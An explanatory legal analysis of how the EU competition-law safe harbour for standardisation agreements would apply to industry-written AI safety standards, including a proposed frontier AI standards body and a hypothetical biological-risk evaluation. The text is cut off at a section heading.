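# The EU safe harbour for standardisation agreements and industry-set AI safety standards

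## What are the four conditions, and what does meeting them achieve?

A technical standard is a set of requirements that products, services or methods may meet. Common standards let phones from different makers work on one network, and buyers of lifts and helmets rely on standards for safety. The companies with the expertise to write a standard are mostly those that will sell the products. Many standards are therefore agreements between competitors, the kind most suspect under European Union competition law. The law firm Bird & Bird writes that "in essence standardisation agreements are cartel agreements". The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law alongside national authorities, nonetheless regards most standards as good for the economy. In 2023 it restated what competition lawyers call a safe harbour, four conditions under which it expects a standardisation agreement not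 to restrict competition.

Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete hard for customers, but some of them also want common safety requirements. Press reports in September 2026 described a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a joint body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Suppose such a body wrote a standard for testing, before release, whether a model helps users make biological weapons. The test would cost money and could delay a product's release, and competitors would have agreed on its content. When would such an agreement breach EU law?

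### What Article 101 prohibits

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions of associations of undertakings and concerted practices that may affect trade between Member States and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Article 101(3) lifts the prohibition for agreements that meet four conditions.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), or Horizontal Guidelines, define an undertaking as any entity that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form or source of funding. This includes a non-profit laboratory that sells access to a model. An association of undertakings is a common body, such as a trade association, that businesses of a similar kind use to coordinate what they do on the market. A standards body founded and run by frontier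 developers would very probably be one, so its decisions would fall under Article 101 even if its members had never signed a contract with each other. A charity that drafts tests with developers' money, but sells nothing and takes no instructions from them, is harder to classify, though Article 101 could still apply to any agreement among its funders.

A written agreement is not necessary either. Companies engage in a concerted practice when, without reaching an agreement, they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation and then act on it in the market.

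Being American would not exempt the three companies from Article 101. In *Wood Pulp* (1988) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the prohibition to producers outside the Community because they had carried out their agreement inside it. Government approval would not exempt them either. Article 101 does not apply where national law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition, but the courts have read that exception narrowly. The European Commission adds that companies remain subject to Article 101 when public authorities merely encourage them to cooperate "in order to attain a public policy objective by way of self-regulation". A minister who urges AI laboratories to agree on a biological weapons test therefore gives them no immunity.

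Under a separate Commission notice on agreements of minor importance, an agreement between competitors does not appreciably restrict competition if their combined share is no more than 10% on every affected market and the agreement has no anti-competitive object. A handful of start-ups might qualify, but the leading frontier developers probably would not.

An agreement can breach the rules by either its "object or effect". A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature, such as price fixing, that nobody has to prove its effects. The Court of Justice interprets this category narrowly. Authorities must examine the agreement's content, objectives, and economic and legal context. They may also consider the parties' intentions but do not have to prove them, so an honest wish to make AI safer would not by itself rule out a restriction by object.

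Every other agreement is unlawful only if it is a restriction by effect. Showing this requires comparing actual or likely competition under the agreement with competition as it would have been without it. The agreement must have an appreciable adverse impact on price, output, quality, variety or innovation. For the weapons test, the comparison would be with a world in which each developer designs its own test, or none, and decides alone when a model is fit for release. Some models would reach customers sooner in that world, but some would also be more dangerous, and product quality is one of the things companies compete on.

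If an agreement does restrict competition, the companies can still rely on Article 101(3). They have to show that the agreement produces efficiency gains, that the restrictions are indispensable to those gains, that consumers get a fair share of them, and that the agreement leaves the companies no possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products. The companies bear this burden of proof, whereas the authority or claimant alleging a breach bears it under Article 101(1). Much of a safe harbour's value comes from this difference, because companies inside it should not need Article 101(3) and so should not have to prove that their standard does more good than harm.

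Article 101(2) makes a prohibited agreement automatically void, so no court will enforce it against a member that abandons it. The Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. For a company of Google's size, that could be tens of billions of euros. If an association's infringement relates to its members' activities, its fine can reach 10% of the combined turnover of the members active on the affected market. Customers and excluded rivals can also sue in national courts for full compensation. Since 2004 companies have been unable to notify an agreement and wait for clearance, so they must assess it themselves, with informal guidance from the Commission at best, and bear the risk of error.

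### The four conditions

Chapter 7 of the Horizontal Guidelines deals with standardisation agreements, meaning agreements whose main aim is to define technical or quality requirements. In the final text, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2023) printed on 21 July 2023, all four conditions fit into one sentence, paragraph 451:

1. Participation in developing the standard is unrestricted: every competitor in the affected markets can take part in the process that leads to its selection.
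2. The procedure for adopting the standard is transparent: people with a stake in it can learn of planned, current and finished work in good time.
3. The agreement contains no obligation to comply: companies stay free to sell products that do not follow the standard.
4. The agreement provides effective access to the standard on FRAND terms: anyone can obtain the specification, and a licence to any patents it requires, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which may be royalty-free.

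An agreement must meet all four conditions to fall within the safe harbour. Paragraphs 452 to 457 add detail: one covers participation, one covers transparency, and four cover access. Three of the four on access are about intellectual property, mainly patents. The condition that nobody be obliged to comply with the standard is covered there only by a footnote, which refers to paragraph 464.

That imbalance reflects the industries for which the Commission was writing. In telecoms, a phone maker may need licences from many patent holders before it can sell anything, and Bird & Bird accordingly call access on FRAND terms the most important of the four conditions. Testing an AI model for biological weapons risks may involve no patents. Disputes over an AI safety standard are more likely to be about who took part in setting it and whether a developer is free not to run the test. The safe harbour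 paragraphs cover those matters much more briefly.

### The harms and the markets

The conditions are easier to understand alongside the harms that the European Commission fears. The Commission writes in paragraph 439 that standards generally increase competition and lower costs, and that they may maintain or improve product quality and safety. Paragraphs 441 to 444 then describe how standardisation can cause harm when competitors are involved.

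One danger is collusion. Engineers and lawyers from rival companies meet regularly to write a standard, and they may exchange information that reduces price competition or that limits or controls production. For frontier developers, the sensitive subjects would include planned release dates, prices for model access and spending on computing power. Writing a test for biological weapons requires none of this information, though discussing how long testing should take comes close to discussing when each company will launch.

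A standard can also shut out rival technologies. Different technical solutions can compete for a place in a standard while it is being written, but once the standard-setting group has picked one, the others may face a barrier to entry. This risk is greater if some companies had no part in the choice. For example, if the weapons test accepted only one kind of safeguard, such as a filter that screens users' questions, a developer that had instead removed dangerous biology from its training data might fail even if its model were just as safe. Companies would then have much less commercial reason to research that alternative.

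The remaining danger is denial of access. A company that cannot obtain the specification, or can obtain it only on prohibitive or discriminatory terms, cannot meet the standard however good its product is. The Commission calls this "hold-up" when the owner of a patent that the standard requires refuses to license it, or demands an excessive royalty, after the industry has committed to the standard. The equivalent for a safety test would be the founding members keeping a set of questions or a laboratory procedure to themselves.

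The four conditions protect better against exclusion than against collusion. Open participation makes it harder for incumbents to write a rival's technology out of the standard, and transparency gives the rival some warning. Freedom not to comply leaves a market for products built another way. FRAND terms directly address denial of access. The presence of outsiders and the publication of papers may discourage collusion, but members of a body that met all four conditions on paper could still compare launch dates privately. Chapter 6 of the Guidelines, on information exchange, applies to such conversations however good the standard is.

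When the Commission was revising an earlier version of its guidance, the competition lawyer Marcus Glader argued in *Standardisation and the Commission's new horizontal guidelines* (2010) that closed membership or biased procedures are more likely to restrict competition the more influence the participating companies have and the more firmly they commit themselves to the result. A test from three minor developers could be ignored, but customers would soon include one in their purchasing conditions if the market leaders had all adopted it.

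Exclusion can occur in more than one market, and paragraph 438 lists four that a standard may affect. The first is the market for the goods or services to which the standard relates, here AI models and the services that run on them. The second is a technology market, which is relevant where the standard involves developing or choosing technology, or where companies license intellectual property separately from products. For the weapons test, this might be the market for filters and evaluation software. The third is the market for standard development, if several bodies or agreements exist side by side. The fourth is the market for testing and certification.

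A company may thus have a complaint even if it doesn't build AI models. An auditing firm could lose its business because the new standard recognised only its competitors' methods. Developers could stop adopting a rival standards body's tests. In the first condition, "competitors" means competitors in the market or markets that the standard affects, so a body that counted only model developers might be defining the term too narrowly.

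### How strong the protection is

If the weapons test meets all four conditions, then under paragraph 451 the agreement will "generally" not restrict competition within the meaning of Article 101(1). The word "generally" leaves room for unusual cases. The European Commission warns in the introduction to the Guidelines that they are not a "checklist" to be applied mechanically and that each case must be assessed on its own facts.

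The safe harbour does not protect agreements that restrict competition by object, since paragraph 448 limits the discussion of effects to standardisation agreements that do not. If developers used the weapons test as cover for an agreement to keep a newcomer off the market, open meetings and free copies of the specification would not protect them. Article 102, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position, can also apply to the same conduct.

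Many other agreements don't need the safe harbour. Paragraph 448 also states that, without market power, a standardisation agreement "is not capable of producing restrictive effects on competition". Market power is the ability to keep prices profitably above competitive levels for a period of time, or to keep output, quality, variety or innovation below them. A breach of Article 101(1) requires less market power than the dominance required under Article 102. The Commission infers that restrictive effects are most unlikely where several voluntary standards compete effectively. If developers could choose among several respected weapons tests, and customers accepted any of them, even a rather closed group could write one without much legal risk.

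The four conditions are meant for the agreements in between, those that "may create market power" (paragraph 449). A safety standard from the largest frontier developers could easily be one of these. The companies may already have market power, and a test that most of the industry adopts can give them more, because they would then control one of the requirements for selling a model.

A standardisation agreement that fails to meet "any or all" of the principles may still be lawful, because paragraph 450 creates no presumption that it restricts competition. The companies must then assess for themselves whether it does, based on its likely effects on the markets concerned, and if so, whether Article 101(3) exempts it. Under the same paragraph, standards bodies remain free to adopt different rules that comply with competition law, on the ground that competition between models of standard-setting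 is beneficial.

The safe harbour gives companies weaker protection than they get for some other kinds of agreement. A block exemption regulation is binding law that exempts a category of agreements from the prohibition if they meet its terms, even if they restrict competition. A national court hearing a private claim cannot declare a block-exempted agreement void. An authority that wants to stop one must first withdraw the benefit of the exemption, and the withdrawal applies only to the future. The EU has two such regulations for cooperation between competitors, one for joint research and development and one for specialisation in production, but none for standards.

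| | Safe harbour for standards | Block exemption regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Commission guidance | Binding regulation |
| Result of meeting the terms | The agreement generally does not restrict competition | The agreement is exempt even if it restricts competition |
| National courts | May reach a different view | Must apply it |

Two developers that jointly researched how to detect dangerous biological knowledge in a model might come under the research and development regulation, if they met its conditions. If they then worked with others to turn the results into an industry test, they would have to rely on the safe harbour for that part.

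In *Expedia* (C-226/11), decided in December 2012, the Court of Justice held that the Commission's notice on agreements of minor importance does not bind national authorities or courts. They can act against an agreement below the notice's market share thresholds if it restricts competition appreciably. The Commission, however, limits its own discretion by publishing such rules, and cannot depart from them without infringing general principles of law such as equal treatment. The same reasoning appears to apply to the Horizontal Guidelines. The law firm HFW noted that the previous version did not bind the courts, and the current text leaves the Court of Justice free to interpret Article 101 as it sees fit.

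Meeting the four conditions would therefore give SAFA, or any similar body, considerable assurance against a Commission investigation but less against a private lawsuit. A developer that failed the weapons test and lost customers as a result could ask a court in Hamburg or The Hague to find a breach of Article 101, even if the Commission had no objection to the standard. The judge would probably give weight to the Guidelines, because they draw heavily on case law and past decisions, but would not have to follow them.

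### From 2001 to 2023

The Commission was interested in open standard-setting before it issued any guidelines on the subject. In December 1986 it decided that X/Open, a group of computer companies working on common software standards, restricted competition because its membership was closed, but it granted the group an exemption. The Horizontal Guidelines of 2001 turned this thinking into general advice and, as Glader observed, already took a safe harbour approach.

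The 2010 revision followed a series of disputes over patents in technology standards. The best known involved Rambus, a memory chip designer that the Commission suspected of hiding relevant patents while an industry body was writing its standard and then claiming royalties. The draft asked patent holders to disclose their patents in advance and to promise irrevocably, in writing, to license them on FRAND terms. Glader wrote that a safe harbour is useful for formal standards bodies and other initiatives with broad industry participation, but that small specialised consortia were multiplying and the draft gave little concrete guidance on how the Commission would judge agreements outside the safe harbour. This criticism matters for AI because a body founded by three developers looks more like such a consortium than an international standards organisation.

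Paragraph 280 of the final version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2011), set out the four conditions in almost their present wording. A separate part, paragraphs 292 to 299, covered how to assess the effects of agreements that depart from them. A month after publication, a Commission official speaking in a personal capacity gave a shorter version in *Standards and IPR* (Hellström, 2011), saying that the guidelines recognise the benefits of standardisation on condition that the process is transparent, any restrictions are indispensable, and the standard is available to everyone who wants to use it.

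The 2023 version changed less than its length suggests. In the central sentence, "normally" became "generally" and "access" became "effective access". The new version gives more guidance on calculating FRAND royalties and disclosing patents, and it moves standard terms (common contract clauses) into their own chapter. Bird & Bird concluded that the general approach to standardisation had not changed.

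Participation is the main exception. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), another law firm, found "greater flexibility to restrict participation" in the new chapter. The 2011 text had described two situations in which a closed process might do no harm: when several standards and standards bodies compete, and when the standard could not have come about with more participants. Paragraph 470 now adds a temporary restriction meant to speed up the work, for example at the start, provided that all competitors have an opportunity to be involved at major milestones. Three developers that wanted to write a first draft of the weapons test before inviting others would naturally rely on this paragraph.

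Paragraph 470 concerns the assessment of agreements that depart from the four conditions, so it can support a body outside the safe harbour but does not make the safe harbour easier to qualify for. For bodies that want to qualify, the 2023 text is if anything stricter than the old one. A new footnote to paragraph 452 extends unrestricted participation to every step of the process, including preparatory work in special interest groups within the standards body. A closed drafting phase may well be lawful, but the founders would have to show that from its effects on competition.

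## Which AI safety practices count as standards, and who is drafting them?

Only standardisation agreements can use the safe harbour. Under paragraph 436 of the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, these agreements can set requirements for products, production processes, services and methods. Future products count too, so developers can write a standard for models that nobody has trained yet.

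It does not matter who the parties to a standardisation agreement are. A footnote to paragraph 436 of the Guidelines covers formal standards bodies, consortia and "agreements between independent undertakings". Two rival laboratories that agree on a common test by email have therefore made a standardisation agreement, even if neither would call the test a standard. The terms for obtaining a quality mark or a regulator's approval can also be a standard. If developers created a "safe for release" label, chapter 7 would cover the requirements for using it.

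The Guidelines do not cover technical standards that public authorities produce in exercising public powers. This exclusion could soon matter in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, each of which would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government-set safety standards, and a developer that obeyed them would not be making an agreement with its competitors. The other two bills rely on independent organisations to verify models, so private bodies might have to write testing methods.

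The Guidelines also exclude standards for professional services, such as the rules for admission to a liberal profession. Someone might argue that this exclusion covers the licensing of individual AI auditors, but it would not cover criteria for what an audit must check.

### Sorting the practices

| Practice | Standardisation agreement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation method | Yes | It defines a method |
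| Content-provenance specification | Yes | It defines a technical format |
| Incident-reporting format | Yes | It defines a process, though sharing the reports is a separate matter |
| Audit criteria | Yes | They define what a safeguard must achieve |
| Capability threshold | Usually | It depends on what follows when a model crosses the threshold |
| Broad principles | Usually not | Nobody can measure compliance |
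| One laboratory's own safety policy | No | The company acts alone |
| Promise to slow development | No | It limits output and sets no technical requirement |

Content provenance is the easiest practice to classify as a standard, because a provenance specification is a compatibility standard much like those in telecoms. It defines how a camera or image generator attaches a signed record of origin to a file, so that other companies' software can read it.

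The rules for incident reporting are a separate matter from the reports themselves. When developers agree on what counts as an incident, what a report must contain and how soon it is due, they are setting requirements for a process. If the reports then go to competitors and reveal the abilities of an unreleased model, chapter 6 on information exchange applies to the reports.

Capability thresholds are harder to classify because a single document could combine technical requirements with a restriction on output. A threshold is a level of ability at which a developer takes extra precautions, such as the ability to guide someone with basic training through making a known pathogen. An agreement on how to measure that level is a technical requirement, and so is an agreement that models above it need stronger protection against theft. But an agreement that no developer will train a larger model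 once one of them reaches the threshold restricts output.

Many current thresholds come from policies that companies wrote for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Article 101 does not apply to a company acting alone or to arrangements within a single undertaking, so Google DeepMind can write a test for the rest of Google without making an agreement in the legal sense. The European Commission treats companies as one undertaking only where one has decisive influence over the other. A minority shareholding such as Google's in Anthropic does not by itself establish decisive influence.

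Similar policies do not prove an agreement either. In a second *Wood Pulp* judgment, in 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Laboratories publish their safety policies, so one could copy a rival's threshold because it looks sensible. That explanation would no longer be available if the two had discussed the wording first.

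At the other extreme, many companies sign texts that require little in particular. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that followed a meeting with King Charles III. They commit the companies to a human-centred approach. An engineer could not test a model against that, so the principles are probably not a standardisation agreement, and they seem unlikely to restrict competition anyway.

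### Cooperation that mixes several activities

Developers might research a test together, agree to use it and then open a laboratory to run it. Every relevant chapter of the Guidelines generally applies to such combined cooperation, but the guidance for its "centre of gravity" prevails when assessing whether the cooperation as a whole restricts competition by object or by effect.

Under paragraph 7, two factors are particularly relevant to finding the centre of gravity: the starting point of the cooperation, and how far the companies have integrated its various functions. The European Commission gives the example of joint research followed by joint production. Research is generally the centre of gravity when joint production depends on the research succeeding. If the companies would have produced together anyway, the centre of gravity is production. Two further examples combine specialisation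 or production with joint selling. None of these examples involves standards, so developers have to reason by analogy.

Two developers might study how to detect dangerous biological knowledge in a model, and plan to propose a standard only if they find a reliable method. The chapter on research and development would probably apply to their agreement. SAFA's founders, by contrast, want common rules and would do any joint research to help write them, so its centre of gravity is more likely to be standardisation. That could change if the founders merged their safety research teams.

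The test determines only which chapter of the Guidelines prevails, not whether a block exemption applies. If developers set out to slow each other down and added a safety test afterwards, the chapter on standards would probably not govern the whole arrangement.

### Existing bodies

Private organisations already produce much of this material. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes papers on topics such as capability thresholds and the evaluation of biological risks. Most of these papers describe good practice without setting a level that a model must reach, so they are closer to preparatory work than to finished standards. The Forum's members also exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, and the main guidance on such exchanges is chapter 6 of the Horizontal Guidelines.

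MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, first made benchmarks for the speed of machine-learning systems. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests chatbots with thousands of prompts across twelve hazard categories and grades their answers on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. A customer can write a minimum grade into a contract, so AILuminate already works as a quality requirement, unlike a Forum paper.

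The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a widely used specification for provenance records. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies founded it in 2021, and its members include camera makers and news organisations as well as AI developers. Many of them do not compete with each other, but the concerns in chapter 7 arise where competitors are involved. These include potential competitors, meaning companies that could realistically enter the market within a short period.

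### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan for SAFA goes back to a proposal that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He proposed a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, explains that the body was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the US securities industry funds and which polices brokers under government oversight. The AI laboratories would pay for the new body, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, a power well outside the definition of a standard.

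OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

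The name SAFA and most of the details come from a single article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* of 24 September, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Under the plan, no public authority would supervise the rules that competitors wrote for each other. This differs greatly from FINRA and makes competition law more important.

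The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. Reports give two explanations, and both may be true. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the stall to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same article, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

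李 adds that the White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government stepped in further. Under EU law this looks like encouragement, which gives no immunity. The European Commission cites *French Beef* (2006), in which federations of farmers and slaughterers agreed minimum cattle prices after the French agriculture minister had pressed them to reach a deal. An EU court still upheld the cartel finding against them.

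SAFA plans to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The testing and reporting rules easily fit the definition of a standard. Certifying auditors affects a separate market. The work on existing commitments has received less attention but may change the legal position most. A laboratory that follows its own safety policy is acting alone, but if SAFA's members agree on how they should all interpret such policies, they have made a standardisation agreement.

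In September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work. Membership rules and enforcement powers were also unsettled. SAFA would write the criteria that determine which models need assessment. Those criteria were not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but they could later if the models became capable enough. In early December 2026, the target launch dates were still ahead, so any legal analysis of SAFA can only assess the plan.

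SAFA would still fall under Article 101 if it were set up as a joint venture instead of a members' association, because the Commission would generally apply its prohibition to the agreement that created the venture.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised four layers of oversight:

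- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The administration announced no means of enforcement. President Trump said he expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

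The companies have since agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

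For now, the accord looks more like a set of parallel promises about governance than a standardisation agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of standards", but that does not settle its legal status. Requirements for how a company organises itself can be standards, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of them, but the accord is vaguer than those. It calls for "robust" controls without defining them, and each company is to have its own minimum internal standards.

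This could change quickly. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and share best practices, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If they compared drafts of their minimum standards before 31 January and settled on a common text, they would have made a standardisation agreement, even without SAFA or any other body.

### Why EU law can reach an American body

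SAFA's three founders and the accord's six signatories are all American. EU competition law can still apply to what they agree, on either of two grounds.

One ground for applying EU competition law to an agreement between foreign companies is that they implement it in the EU. The Court of Justice decided *Wood Pulp* on this ground in 1988, and it did not matter whether the foreign producers sold through subsidiaries, agents or branches in the Community, or had none. A developer in San Francisco that sells access to its models to customers in Lyon is in much the same position. If an agreed test determines which models the developer offers those customers and when, the developer is probably implementing the agreement in the EU.

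The producers' American trade association fared better than its members because the Court annulled the Commission's decision against it, finding that it had played no separate part in carrying out the price agreements. A body that only published recommendations might try the same defence. That defence would be harder for SAFA if it certified the auditors who checked models on sale in Europe. In either case, SAFA's members would remain exposed to liability.

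*Wood Pulp* also shows that an American antitrust exemption would do little to protect AI developers in Europe. US law allowed the association's members to form an export cartel, but the Court saw no conflict with Community law because it did not require them to form one. The same reasoning would apply if Congress exempted AI developers' safety cooperation from antitrust law.

EU competition law also applies where conduct will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU, as the Court confirmed in *Intel* (C-413/14 P, 2017). Intel had paid Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to delay or cancel laptops that used a rival's processors. It argued that these arrangements concerned chips for delivery in China and could have had little effect in Europe. The Court replied that probable effects were enough to meet the foreseeability requirement, and that authorities must look at a company's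 conduct as a whole instead of splitting it into pieces too small to matter. The case concerned abuse of dominance under Article 102, but the Court relied on an aim that Article 102 shares with Article 101.

Frontier developers usually release much the same model in many countries, so a standard that held back a model in the United States would often hold it back from European customers too. A standard that covered only models developers supply to the US military would probably satisfy neither test.

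### The example standard

The biological weapons test needs more detail before anyone can apply the four conditions to it. All the facts that follow are invented.

Five frontier developers, four American and one European, account for 80% of EU sales of access to general-purpose AI models. Smaller companies account for the rest, and some of them publish their models for anyone to download. The five frontier developers set up a non-profit body in California. Its staff and specialists from the five companies draft a test for developers to run before they release a model.

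The model answers 400 questions about obtaining, growing and spreading dangerous pathogens. Then 100 volunteers with basic training in biology write plans for a series of laboratory tasks. Half have the model's help and half have only a search engine. Experts grade the plans without knowing who had help. A model passes if it answers few enough of the questions correctly and the volunteers who used it do not outscore the others by more than an agreed margin. The test takes six weeks and costs €2 million.

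This example standard is a standardisation agreement because it defines a method and a level of quality. The five developers are competitors, and their combined market share is far above the 10% limit in the Commission's notice on agreements of minor importance. EU law applies even though the body is based in California, because the developers sell to European customers. The developers have not yet decided who else may help draft the test, whether a developer may release a model without running the test, or who may see the 400 questions.

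## Who must be allowed to take part, and what must outsiders be shown?

To meet the first condition of the safe harbour, the five developers in the example must let every competitor in the affected markets help write their weapons test. To meet the second, they must let people with a stake in the test, such as customers and auditors, follow the work as it happens. Both conditions are harder to meet than usual because the people who draft a test about biological weapons will handle material that nobody should publish.

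### What the two conditions require

Unrestricted participation under paragraph 452 of the Horizontal Guidelines extends to preparatory groups, because decisions made there often determine what follows. If biologists from the five developers agreed in private on which kinds of knowledge count as dangerous, companies that joined later could only argue about details.

Paragraph 452 also calls for objective and non-discriminatory procedures for allocating votes. One vote per company would be the simplest procedure. Votes in proportion to spending on computing power would be objective, since anyone could calculate them, but would be hard to defend as non-discriminatory because they would keep the largest developers in control. The rules should also cover linked companies. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, so a smaller rival might reasonably ask whether the two should vote separately.

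A standards body that has to choose between technologies should also have objective criteria for that choice. Suppose one company wants to test models with exam questions alone and another wants trials with volunteers. Before looking at either proposal, the body could agree to prefer the method that gives the same result in two laboratories at a reasonable cost.

Companies other than model developers also have a claim to take part. Paragraph 473 warns against excluding companies that supply technology but do not sell the final product, because the standard could then miss better technology. For the weapons test, these would include makers of filters and evaluation software.

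A body can also fail the first condition when most of its industry takes part. The European Commission gives the example of a widely used safety standard that most competitors helped to develop. A newcomer had already built a product that performed equally well, as the body's technical committee recognised, but the members wrote the specifications, without objective justification, so that this product could not comply. The Commission concludes that participation was not unrestricted and that the process did not seem transparent. A weapons test that gave credit for filters but not for a developer's removal of dangerous biology from its training data could fail in the same way.

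Paragraph 453 requires that stakeholders be able to follow the work "in good time at each stage". A public work programme, published drafts and adequate periods for comment would probably meet this requirement, but announcing a finished test on a website would not.

The second condition gives stakeholders information but no vote. Some critics of industry-led standards want more. After AI executives proposed a common standards framework to the G7 governments, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments and civil society should have a place in the process. The first condition does not require this, because ministries and charities do not compete with AI companies such as OpenAI. Admitting them would still make a standards body's position safer, because the Commission expects a standard to better reflect everyone's interests when more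 stakeholders can influence it.

### X/Open: publishing the result was not enough

European computer makers founded X/Open in 1984 to agree on a common software interface based on AT&T's Unix operating system, so that a program written for one maker's machines would run on another's. The members made decisions by simple majority, including whether to admit new members. In August 1985 they notified their agreements to the Commission, as companies could at the time.

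The members intended to publish their results for anyone to use. According to a footnote in the Guidelines, the European Commission still found a restriction of competition, because companies outside the group could not influence the results or gain the know-how and technical understanding that members were likely to get from the work. Unlike members, they also could not start implementing a standard before its adoption.

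All of this applies to the weapons test. A developer that spent six months drafting it would know why the pass mark was set where it is and which safeguards tend to work. It could use that knowledge to prepare its next model while a rival waited for the published version. The drafter could then release its model on time, but the rival might have to delay.

X/Open nevertheless obtained an exemption, which ran from August 1985 to November 1990. The Commission accepted that the group could not achieve its aims if every willing company had a right to join, because a larger membership would be hard to manage and might prevent appropriate proposals from passing. It called the group's willingness to release results as quickly as possible an essential element of its decision. The European Commission's *Decisions Art. 81/82 (ex 85/86)* records that the exemption came with conditions and obligations.

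The same reasoning still appears in paragraph 481 of the Guidelines, which concerns Article 101(3). Participation should generally be open unless that would cause significant inefficiencies, such as long delays. Unlike X/Open, an AI standards body with closed membership could not ask the Commission for a formal exemption.

### Ship Classification: how a safety body opened up

A closer precedent for AI comes from shipping. Classification societies write technical rules for the design and construction of ships, and inspect ships to check that they comply. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) sets common minimum requirements that its members build into their own rules. It works on safety, and its members compete for business.

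In 2009 the Commission was concerned that IACS might have prevented other societies from joining, taking part in its technical working groups or seeing its background documents, MLex reported at the time. This would have made it harder for those societies to enter the market and grow, according to European Sources Online. Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS pledges on ship classification* describes the lack of access to technical information as the main problem.

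IACS offered commitments without admitting an infringement. The Commission asked other market participants to comment on them and made them binding on 14 October 2009. They remained binding until October 2014, according to Dziennik Urzędowy Unii Europejskiej (2010), the Polish edition of the EU's Official Journal. The full text of the commitments, IACS's *CASE COMP/39416 SHIP CLASSIFICATION*, is detailed enough to serve as a model for an AI body.

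IACS promised to apply ten published membership criteria uniformly. An applicant had to show, for example, that it could develop and maintain its own classification rules, that it had enough inspectors for the size of its fleet and that it was independent of shipowners and shipbuilders. IACS had to give written reasons for every membership decision, and an applicant could appeal to an independent board. A society that met every criterion except a record of contributing to joint technical work could join without voting rights. It gained full voting rights automatically if it contributed satisfactorily for three years.

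Classification societies outside IACS could still take part in its technical work. IACS undertook to set up an online forum showing all work leading to new technical resolutions, including the first drafts, and to charge only what the forum cost to run. A non-member could ask to join the working group responsible for a new item within a month of the item's announcement. In the group, it had the same information and opportunities to speak as members. The chair had to summarise all views in the group's recommendation, but only members could adopt the result.

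IACS also promised to publish its resolutions at the same time as members received them, together with the technical background documents and a file of the main points of discussion. An outsider could appeal if IACS withheld a resolution or background document that its members could see.

The Commission accepted these commitments in 2009 without finding an infringement, so they show what satisfied it then and may go further than the law requires. They also support the use of strict entry requirements. The Commission considered that the new criteria protected the quality of the work by admitting only technically competent societies, and that they did not hinder any competent society that wanted to join.

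An AI body that copied IACS exactly might still fall outside the safe harbour. A footnote to paragraph 470 treats "a more limited participant status" as a restriction on participation, and outsiders in IACS's working groups could speak but not vote. The Guidelines cite the case as an example of how to reduce the harm from restricted participation and of what Article 101(3) may allow. Such a body would therefore have good arguments about the effects of its rules, but it should not assume that it meets the safe harbour's first condition, on participation.

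### Membership of the Frontier Model Forum and SAFA

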